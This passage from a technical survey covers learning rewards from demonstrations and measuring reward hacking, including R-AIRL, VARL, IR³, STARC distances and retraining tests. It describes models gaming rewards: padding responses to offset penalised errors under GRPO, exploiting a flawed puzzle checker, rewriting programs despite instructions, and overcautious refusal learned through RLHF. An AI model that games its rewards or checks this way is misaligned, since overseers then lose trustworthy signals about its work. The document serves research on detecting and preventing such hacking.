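A single score for a long piece of reasoning doesn't reveal which step went wrong. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt AIRL to score individual tokens. Their method, R-AIRL, repeats these steps:

1. Sample eight responses to each question.
2. Label the expert's reasoning "good", along with every response whose final answer matches the expert's. Label the other responses "bad", along with copies of the expert's reasoning that contain deliberate errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.
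3. Train a discriminator to estimate, at each token, the probability $D(y_t)$ that the text so far belongs to the good class.
4. Convert this into AIRL's two-signed reward and average it over the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log D(y_t)-\log(1-D(y_t))\big]$$

5. Train the language model on $\bar r$ with GRPO.

The *dense* version scores every token, the *interval* version scores every fifteenth, and the *sparse* version scores only the last. Unscored tokens take the value of the next scored one. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in tests of school arithmetic (GSM8K), many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medicine (MedReason). The 95% intervals extend roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points either side of each percentage.

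| Questions | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
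| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

R-AIRL's best version beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, but only the gains on arithmetic are clearly larger than the uncertainty. Denser rewards often made results worse. On MMLU-Pro, Fanconi and colleagues found cases where the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, and these were more common with denser rewards. They attribute this to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier.

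Although the dense reward scores each token, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage $A_i$, based on the response's average score. The model may therefore be able to offset a mistake by adding harmless text. For example, if eight tokens earn 1 each and two tokens containing an error earn −3 each, the average is 0.2. Adding ten harmless tokens that earn 1 each raises it to 0.6.

The dense reward shows that a reward can be good at ranking finished answers and finding mistakes and still be a poor target for training. In its worst case, training on it left the model with 38.4% accuracy on arithmetic, but taking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy to 55.7%. In correct reasoning with one inserted mistake, the largest drop in reward fell within seven tokens of the mistake in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

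### Which stabilisers helped?

Fanconi and colleagues use three measures to keep the reward stable and make it harder to hack. They train the discriminator on a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches, update it three times for each policy update, and clip token rewards to a fixed range. With a range of −5 to 5, a token that the discriminator rates 99.995% likely to be good gets the same reward as one it rates 99.3% likely.

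They tested only the clipping separately, using a smaller Llama model on arithmetic. Clipping didn't improve accuracy. The model answered 58% of questions correctly without it and between 52% and 58% with five different clipping ranges. The replay buffer and the extra discriminator updates stayed in place throughout this test and may have made clipping unnecessary, but their effects weren't measured. The RARO and GAD experiments support replay in similar methods, but don't test extra discriminator updates.

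The labels made a much larger difference. When Fanconi and colleagues stopped labeling responses by whether they agreed with the expert's answer, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 56% to 31%, and the correlation between the reward and correctness fell from 0.47 to 0.18. Without those labels, the discriminator could tell the expert's responses from the model's by style alone. Adding the deliberate errors raised the correlation to 0.54 and made the reward depend less on formatting, but it hardly changed the trained model's accuracy.

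Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier, but comparing final answers with the expert's comes close to using one, because it checks correctness whenever the expert is right. Rewarding correct final answers directly did better than every version of R-AIRL in all nine cases. The results don't show that the method would work for essays or legal advice, where two good responses rarely end in the same short answer.

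### Combining a discriminator with a test

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, give the two jobs to separate parts of the reward. A program tests whether a response is correct, and a discriminator estimates whether a person wrote it. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the test}]\times D$$

The method uses $D$ itself as the reward because AIRL's reward, which can be positive or negative, would penalise some correct answers. Under AIRL's reward, a correct answer with $D = 0.2$ would get −1.4, while a wrong answer would get 0.

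In one experiment, the model had to fix bugs in short programs. Training on the tests alone made it rewrite the programs from scratch, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept its changes small, like a human programmer's, but didn't make its fixes more accurate, because the discriminator had learned what human fixes look like but not whether a fix works. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the changes small.

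A discriminator can still help when the test is faulty. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, a model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the flaw. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with little hacking. The discriminator presumably helped because the human solutions didn't use the flaw, so exploiting it looked unusual. An exploit that resembled a human solution would pass both parts of the reward. So would an exploit hidden in text that the discriminator doesn't receive. In the bug-fixing task, for example, Damani and colleagues remove the model's reasoning so that the discriminator can't judge by it.

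### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to examine a model after training. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns a reward from people's preferences between responses. Such a model may have learned that long answers score well whether or not they are accurate. *IR³* treats the model's responses as demonstrations and tries to recover a reward that explains them.

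It runs the reweighting rule for training with a KL penalty of size $\beta$ backwards. Comparing the model before training, $\pi_0$, with the model after it, $\pi_E$, gives the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

If training made one response four times as likely and left another unchanged, the first must have scored $1.39\beta$ higher. IR³ works as follows:

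1. For each prompt, take one response from the trained model and several from the original, and train a network to pick out the trained model's. The network's score serves as the recovered reward.
2. Train a *sparse autoencoder* on the network's last layer before the score. This rewrites the layer's activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, so the reward becomes a sum of contributions from features that people can inspect.
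3. Collect some responses that are known to be hacks. For each feature $i$, compare its average contribution on them, $\bar H_i$, with its usual mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

4. Flag the features that raise the reward on hacked responses and have $H_i$ above 2. Their contributions form the hacking part of the reward, and the rest form the clean part.
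5. Retrain the model using this split.

Suppose a feature for long answers usually contributes 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 1.1 on the hacked responses. Its $H_i$ is 3, so IR³ flags it. A feature for answering the question might usually contribute 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contribute 2.1 on the hacked responses. Its $H_i$ is only 0.2, so it stays in the clean part.

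Beigi and colleagues propose four ways to retrain the model. It can maximise the clean part of the reward alone, maximise that part minus a multiple of the hacking part, or maximise the clean part while keeping the hacking part within a limit. The fourth way avoids reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on its own responses that score well for legitimate reasons.

Beigi and colleagues tested IR³ on three kinds of hacking: over-optimising a synthetic reward, writing overlong answers and refusing requests out of excessive caution. The recovered rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or higher, and models trained on them won about half of their comparisons with the original RLHF models. The flagged features identified hacked responses with over 90% precision and an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for a threshold on the proxy reward. The researchers report that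 all four kinds of retraining consistently reduced hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level.

Many rewards can produce the same model, so the recovered reward is ambiguous, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that IR³ doesn't need the original reward, only one that explains how training changed the model's behaviour. This is a good reply when the goal is diagnosis, because if training made long answers much more common, any reward that explains the change through the formula above has to favour them.

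It's less convincing for retraining, because the reward must also be accurate for responses the model doesn't yet write, and neither model's samples determine how those are scored. The clean part is an inferred reward that stays fixed during retraining, so the retrained model can exploit its errors, although a penalty for moving away from the current model limits how much it can change. A correlation of 0.89 also leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

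IR³'s split puts a feature in the same part for every prompt, but a feature for long answers may be a hack when someone asks for a capital city and legitimate when they ask for a proof. Someone also has to supply examples of each hack, so a hack that nobody has noticed can stay in the clean part and earn reward during retraining.

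## How should methods be compared?

Most experiments so far report how often a trained policy succeeded. A method's success rate can rise because its reward is harder to exploit, because it guides the agent better, or because it was tuned more than its rivals. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to answer four separate questions, but papers often merge the answers into a single score.

| Question | Typical measure | What a good result leaves open |
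|---|---|---|
| Does the policy match the expert? | distance between the states they visit | whether the policy finishes the task |
| Does the policy complete the task? | success rate or true return | whether the inferred reward is the reason |
| Is the reward accurate on held-out behaviour? | correlation with the true return, or AUROC | whether it is accurate on other behaviour |
| Does the reward survive optimisation by a new policy? | true return after training from scratch on the frozen reward | whether it works in other environments |

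A robot can match the expert without completing the task, for example by copying its owner perfectly until the last step and then not emptying the dust box. The Hopper agent trained on a constant reward did fairly well, although its reward contained no information about the expert.

### Accurate rewards, bad policies

Before proposing Aux-AIRL, Cui and colleagues ran the older method SSRR three times on HalfCheetah, where the demonstrations scored 1,085. For each run, they measured how well the inferred reward correlated with the true reward and how well a policy trained on the inferred reward performed.

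| Run | Correlation with the true reward | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.971 | 1,727 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 2,419 |
| 3 | 0.969 | −699 |

The reward with the lowest correlation produced the best policy, and a reward that looked nearly as accurate as any other produced the worst.

SSRR's developers trained five models and reported the one whose reward correlated best with the true reward. Cui and colleagues objected that this isn't practical, because nobody has the true reward for a real task, and reported the average of their own runs instead.

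Cui and colleagues' results also suggest that the selection wouldn't have worked well. Besides SSRR's usual S-shaped curve for relating reward to noise, they tried three other shapes, with three runs each. The run with the highest correlation didn't have the highest return for any of the four shapes, and it had the lowest return for two of them.

The third run may have gone wrong because the reward was bad or because the policy's training was unlucky. These figures don't show which, because each reward comes with only one return. Cui and colleagues say that SSRR is unstable both when it trains AIRL at the start and when it trains the final policy.

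A reward can correlate highly with true performance and still be terrible to optimise. Suppose someone tests a cleaning robot's reward on 100 recorded rollouts. In 99 of them, the share of the floor that the robot cleans ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward equals that share. In the remaining rollout, the robot pulls a rug over the dirt, cleans nothing and gets a reward of 1.1. The correlation is 0.93, but a policy that maximised this reward would pull the rug every time. If the sample had not included the rug rollout, the correlation would be 1. The drawer robot's reward model had a good overall AUROC for much the same reason.

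### Distances between rewards

In a simulator, researchers know the true reward and can compare the inferred reward with it directly. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes the numbers enormously but leaves the ranking of policies the same. A reward of 0.001 for cleaning is numerically close to a penalty of 0.001, but the two produce opposite behaviour.

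Potential shaping causes the same difficulty. Suppose a robot is in either the hall or the kitchen and can stay or switch rooms at each step. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends in the kitchen. With a discount of 0.9, we can shape this reward using a potential $\Phi$ of −10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after EPIC's correction |
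|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | −8 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The shaped reward and the true reward train the same behaviour because a robot that starts in the hall gets the same return under both: 10 for going to the kitchen and staying there, 0 for staying in the hall, and 5.26 for going back and forth forever. Yet the correlation between the two rewards across the four steps is −0.62, and the shaped reward seems to penalise going to the kitchen and strongly reward leaving it.

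The last column comes from EPIC, a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first replaces each reward $r$ with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $A$ is a random action and $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states. In words, it subtracts the average reward for steps out of the current state and adds the discounted average for steps out of the next one. Shaping changes these averages by exactly the amount needed to cancel its effect on $r$. For the shaped step from hall to kitchen, the average reward for steps out of the hall is −4, for steps out of the kitchen it is 6, and overall it is 1, so the corrected value is

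$$-8 + 0.9\times 6 - (-4) - 0.9\times 1 = 0.5$$

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards and converts it into the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 when the corrected rewards agree up to scale and 1 when they are exact opposites. The correction reduces the distance between our two rewards from 0.90 to 0. A reward for ending each step in the hall has an EPIC distance of 1 from both.

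EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics. It draws a step's two states independently, so it also compares rewards on steps that can't happen. In the corridor, sliding from cell 3 back to cell 1 is impossible while the floor is dry, so the reward of 100 for that step has no effect on behaviour, but it still increases the EPIC distance. That increase might be a useful warning to a designer who expects someone to wax the floor, but it's misleading if the designer only wants to know how the reward affects behaviour in the original corridor.

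DARD, a later distance, uses the environment's dynamics in its correction, so it can be more precise when they are known. But like EPIC, it removes only shaping, and it still gives a nonzero distance between rewards that differ only by $S'$-redistribution.

STARC removes both. It is a family of distances, and one simple member takes any fixed policy $\pi$, with $V^\pi(s)$ as its expected return from state $s$, and computes

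$$c(r)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

This is the advantage of taking action $a$ once and then going back to $\pi$. If $\pi$ always stays where it is, the advantage for both of our rewards is 10 for going to the kitchen, −10 for leaving it and 0 for staying in either room. Averaging over next states also removes the 100 for an impossible slide. Each result is then divided by its overall size to remove differences of scale, and the distance between the rewards is the distance between these scaled results.

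Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, and that a large distance means some optimisation would lose a lot. The upper limit covers any change of policy that raises the inferred return, so it also applies to training that stops before the optimum. STARC therefore measures the degree of the problem, which the definition of hackability does not. The EPIC paper proves a limit only for optimal policies, and the DARD paper proves none. According to Skalse and colleagues, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the worst-case loss as they define it. In their experiments, STARC distances also tracked that loss more closely than EPIC or DARD distances did.

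These proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and they apply to the environment whose dynamics were used in the calculation. Coverage is the bigger practical problem. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing an exact EPIC distance requires access to all transitions, which is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, researchers have to estimate the distance from a sample. If the sample comes from the expert's behaviour, it won't include pulling a rug over dirt, so the estimated distance can be close to 0 even for a reward function that rewards doing so.

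On a real task the true reward is unknown, so a designer can't measure how far an inferred reward is from it. But the designer could still measure the distance between rewards inferred in two runs of the same method. If that distance is large, the two rewards can't both be close to the true one, but a small distance doesn't show that either is close, because both runs may have made the same mistake.

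### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

A more direct check is the retraining test, which freezes the inferred reward and trains a new policy on it from scratch. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this new policy the *relearner* and the policy trained alongside the reward the *sampler*. They inferred rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips instead of from demonstrations. In place of a human judge, a program picked the clip with more true reward, with some random errors.

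One experiment on HalfCheetah varied how long the sampler trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, with the number of comparisons held fixed. Ten rewards were learned for each training length, and five relearners were trained on each reward. Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners, so ranking the rewards by their samplers alone would have put them in the wrong order.

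McKinney and colleagues think this happened because a good sampler produces mostly good behaviour. With 8 million steps, nearly all of the clips had a high true reward, so the reward model learned little about how to get from bad running to good running. A new policy needs that guidance because it starts out bad. If this hypothesis is right, a discriminator that trains only on a skilled policy's latest attempts could have the same gap.

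McKinney and colleagues' second experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided by a wall with a narrow doorway. The true reward favours staying in the inside half. The samplers stayed there, so the reward model had little data about the outside half and sometimes scored cells there higher than any inside cell. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers themselves hardly changed. Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different random errors in places without data. It wouldn't remove an error that all five share, such as a preference for one drawer's position.

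The retraining test and reward distances can disagree. In a smaller grid, the EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after about 400,000 steps of sampler training, but the relearners didn't get worse. A distance includes many differences in reward that never come up in a particular training run. McKinney and colleagues warn that their tasks were simple, and that averaging rewards or training samplers for less time may not help on larger problems.

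### What BC-IRL's results show

*BC-IRL* (2023) applies the retraining test to rewards inferred from demonstrations. Its own method trains the policy for one step on the current reward, compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's, and then changes the reward so that such a step would bring the policy's actions closer to the expert's.

In the first task, a point has to move to the centre of a plane in five steps, and there are four demonstrations. The table shows the final squared distance from the goal, averaged over three runs. Guided cost learning and f-IRL are two other methods related to maximum-entropy IRL.

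| | BC-IRL | AIRL | Guided cost learning | f-IRL | Exact maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained alongside the reward | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | none |
| New policy, same starting positions | 0.03 | 0.08 | 2.07 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| New policy, new starting positions | 0.04 | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.04 | 0.36 |

A test that trains a new policy on a learned reward should use both the original starting positions and changed ones. The guided cost learning reward couldn't train a new policy even from the original positions, although the method looks best when judged by the policy trained alongside the reward. The f-IRL reward could train a new policy from the original positions and failed only when they changed.

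AIRL's distance of 0.53 has a standard error of 0.78, so the gap between it and BC-IRL from new positions could be chance. When the researchers trained on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the distance fell to 0.08. The reward was already highest near the goal, but it was uniformly low away from the demonstrated paths, so the new policy took a long time to find the high values. The shorter test alone couldn't have shown that the problem was poor guidance rather than reward hacking.

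BC-IRL's reward also did worse in a version of the task with an obstacle. The policy trained alongside the reward ended 0.08 from the goal, but new policies trained on it ended 0.62 from the goal when they started from the same positions and 0.79 when they started from new ones. With exact maximum-entropy IRL, the distance from new positions was 0.83, so BC-IRL was barely better there.

Another task tested whether it is better to reuse a reward or a policy. A simulated robot arm learned from 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube with sides of 20 cm, then had to reach goals in one with sides of 55 cm.

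| Method | New policy trained on the frozen reward | Old policy reused without training |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 76% | 48% |
| AIRL | 34% | 38% |
| GAIL | not tested | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning | not tested | 35% |

The new policies had an advantage over the old ones because they were trained on the larger range of goals. AIRL's new policies were also trained on this range but succeeded no more often than its old ones, so the extra training helps only if the reward is informative about the new goals.

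### Was it the reward or the training?

Skalse and colleagues object that retraining takes a lot of compute and that a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. McKinney and colleagues concede that someone who needs only a passable policy for the training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. GAIL is an example, because its discriminator isn't meant for reuse.

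A bad result is easier to interpret if a second policy is trained on the true reward with the same algorithm and number of steps. If this policy fails too, the task is too hard for the training setup, and the test provides little evidence about the inferred reward.

The other check is to score the expert's demonstrations with the frozen reward. Suppose the demonstrations get an inferred return of 50, and a new policy that never cleans the floor gets 80. Training worked, but the reward is higher for the wrong behaviour. If the new policy gets only 20, it hasn't maximised the reward, so more training might still fix it. AIRL's slow policies in the point task were an example of the second case.

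### A large comparison from 2021

Small differences in setup can decide which method looks best. Orsini and colleagues, who showed how much survival bias contributes to GAIL's scores, trained 500,000 agents while varying more than 50 design choices at once. For each choice, they looked at the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what someone could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings.

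Their most surprising result was that dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, worked about as well for regularising the discriminator as methods developed for adversarial training, such as the gradient penalty. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and weight decay penalises large weights. Spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply each layer's output can change, was only slightly better. On the four easiest tasks, which earlier papers had often relied on, agents performed excellently without any regulariser.

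The ranking also depended on other settings. Without a regulariser, or with a positive-unlabeled loss like Xu and Denil's, the discriminator did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. With a gradient penalty or dropout, it was much less sensitive to the learning rate. Comparing these methods at one fixed learning rate could therefore make the gradient penalty look far better than it is. The scaling of the agent's observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm.

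Orsini and colleagues had recordings from both people and trained agents for the door and nail tasks, and several conclusions changed when they used the human recordings. Regularisation mattered more, smaller discriminators did better, and hiding the expert's actions from the discriminator helped. The positive-unlabeled loss beat spectral normalisation on both tasks. People pause to think and move at varying speeds, so a discriminator has more quirks to memorise. Two tasks are too few to establish general rules about human data, but the results cast doubt on rankings based only on demonstrations from trained agents.

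The study measured average true return over the course of training, which favours methods that learn fast. It didn't count how often agents exploited the rewards or test whether the rewards could be reused.

### Choosing settings without the true reward

Orsini and colleagues, like most researchers, used the true return to judge which settings were good. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that anyone who has the true reward could train on it directly instead of using imitation. They trained over 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks to find out what happens when researchers choose settings without the true reward.

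One study tested behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL. For each method, it simulated people who try 25 random combinations of settings and keep the one that scores best on some measure. It then checked the true return of the combination they kept.

When the simulated people selected by the true return, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. Some beat it by a lot, which Hussenot and colleagues consider an artefact of the selection, because these methods only try to match the expert. All three did much worse on four tasks with a simulated hand when the people had to select by something other than the true return.

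The best substitute was *state divergence*, here the Wasserstein distance between the states that the agent and the expert visit. This is how far one set of states would have to move, on average, to match the other. Using it to choose both the method and its settings produced policies that did about as well as the expert. Measuring it against demonstrations that the agent hadn't trained on made little difference.

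The inferred return was a poor substitute, and usually did worse than comparing the policy's actions with the expert's in recorded states. Hussenot and colleagues say this is because an adversarial reward keeps changing, so its values aren't comparable between runs. The inferred return is also worth avoiding when the concern is reward hacking, because a run in which the policy exploits the inferred reward may well have the highest inferred return.

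State divergence measures similarity to the expert, so an unemptied dust box would barely affect it, and it would penalize a method like D-REX for outperforming a mediocre demonstrator. Hussenot and colleagues tested it only with expert demonstrations and full access to the simulator's state, and left images and imperfect demonstrators to later work.

Another option is to tune on similar tasks whose true reward is available. This worked less well, even when people tuned on all the other tasks in the same group. With settings chosen on Hopper, adversarial imitation scored 1.19 on Hopper, where 1 is the expert's level, but only 0.12 on a four-legged robot and 0.06 on a humanoid. Behavioural cloning lost less performance, scoring 0.77 and 0.45 on the same two robots. Sensitivity to settings is a drawback that a table of best results doesn't show.

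### What has changed since

Tuning with the true reward is still common. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) searched over settings for every algorithm, which is fairer than tuning only a favourite. It scored each setting by the best of ten evaluations during training, each measuring the average true reward over ten rollouts. But the best of several short evaluations is partly luck. A policy that succeeded half the time throughout training would, on average, show 74% success in its best evaluation, so the chosen policy needs a fresh evaluation.

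*SynIL* (September 2026) set one of its parameters by hand to get the highest correlation with the true reward. Five years earlier, Cui and colleagues had objected to choosing a run this way.

Researchers have made clearer progress in what they measure. In the 2026 drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues counted wrong drawers as well as successes; success rates alone would have shown only an improvement. The tests of Dream2Reward checked whether the policies with the highest inferred reward had actually succeeded. Both checks require far fewer than 500,000 agents and match the definition of reward hacking more closely than average return does.

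### A protocol

A comparison of two reward-learning methods in simulation could go as follows:

1. Before training, write down the true measure of success and the failures to count, such as covering the dirt, standing still or ending the episode early. Whoever tunes the methods shouldn't see these results.
2. Run each method with and without the auxiliary objective in question, and change nothing else.
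3. Add controls that train on the true reward and on a constant reward, and a policy from behavioural cloning. If episodes can end early, try both a positive and a negative constant.
4. Give every method the same number of random settings, say 25, and choose among them by state divergence or by results on other tasks. Use only the other tasks for methods that are meant to outdo the demonstrator.
5. With the chosen settings, learn five rewards from new random seeds. Freeze each one and train five new policies on it, from both the original starting positions and new ones.
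6. Record the inferred and true returns throughout training, and count each failure from step 1.
7. Measure the reward's accuracy separately for each kind of failure, on attempts from both early and late in training.
8. Report every run.

The five-by-five design is a smaller version of the one McKinney and colleagues used. If all five policies trained on one reward fail, the reward is probably at fault, but if only one fails, that training run was probably unlucky. SSRR's return of −699 could have come from a bad reward or an unlucky run. Testing one method with this design takes 25 runs for tuning, 5 to learn the rewards and 50 for retraining.

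Trying the same number of settings for each method matters because some methods are harder to tune than others. Suppose one method works with half of all settings and another with one in twenty. With five random tries each, the chance of finding a working setting is 97% for the first method and 23% for the second. With 50 tries, the second method's chance rises to 92%, and the difference almost disappears. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) accounts for this by reporting each method's expected performance after a given number of random tries. In one environment, it instead tuned the learning rate for a competing method and used that rate for all methods, so that any advantage went to the competitor.

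If the reward keeps changing, scoring every saved policy with one frozen copy of the discriminator makes the inferred returns in step 6 comparable over time. A rise in the inferred return is then evidence of hacking if the true return falls, or if one of the listed failures becomes more common than in the control trained on the true reward.

Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes many attempts. If a robot never covers the dirt with a rug in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%. Running that many attempts on a physical robot may be practical for a few final policies but not for every setting, so tuning has to happen in simulation or on recordings. Someone should also watch the highest-scoring attempts, because a list of tricks written before training won't include those nobody had thought of.
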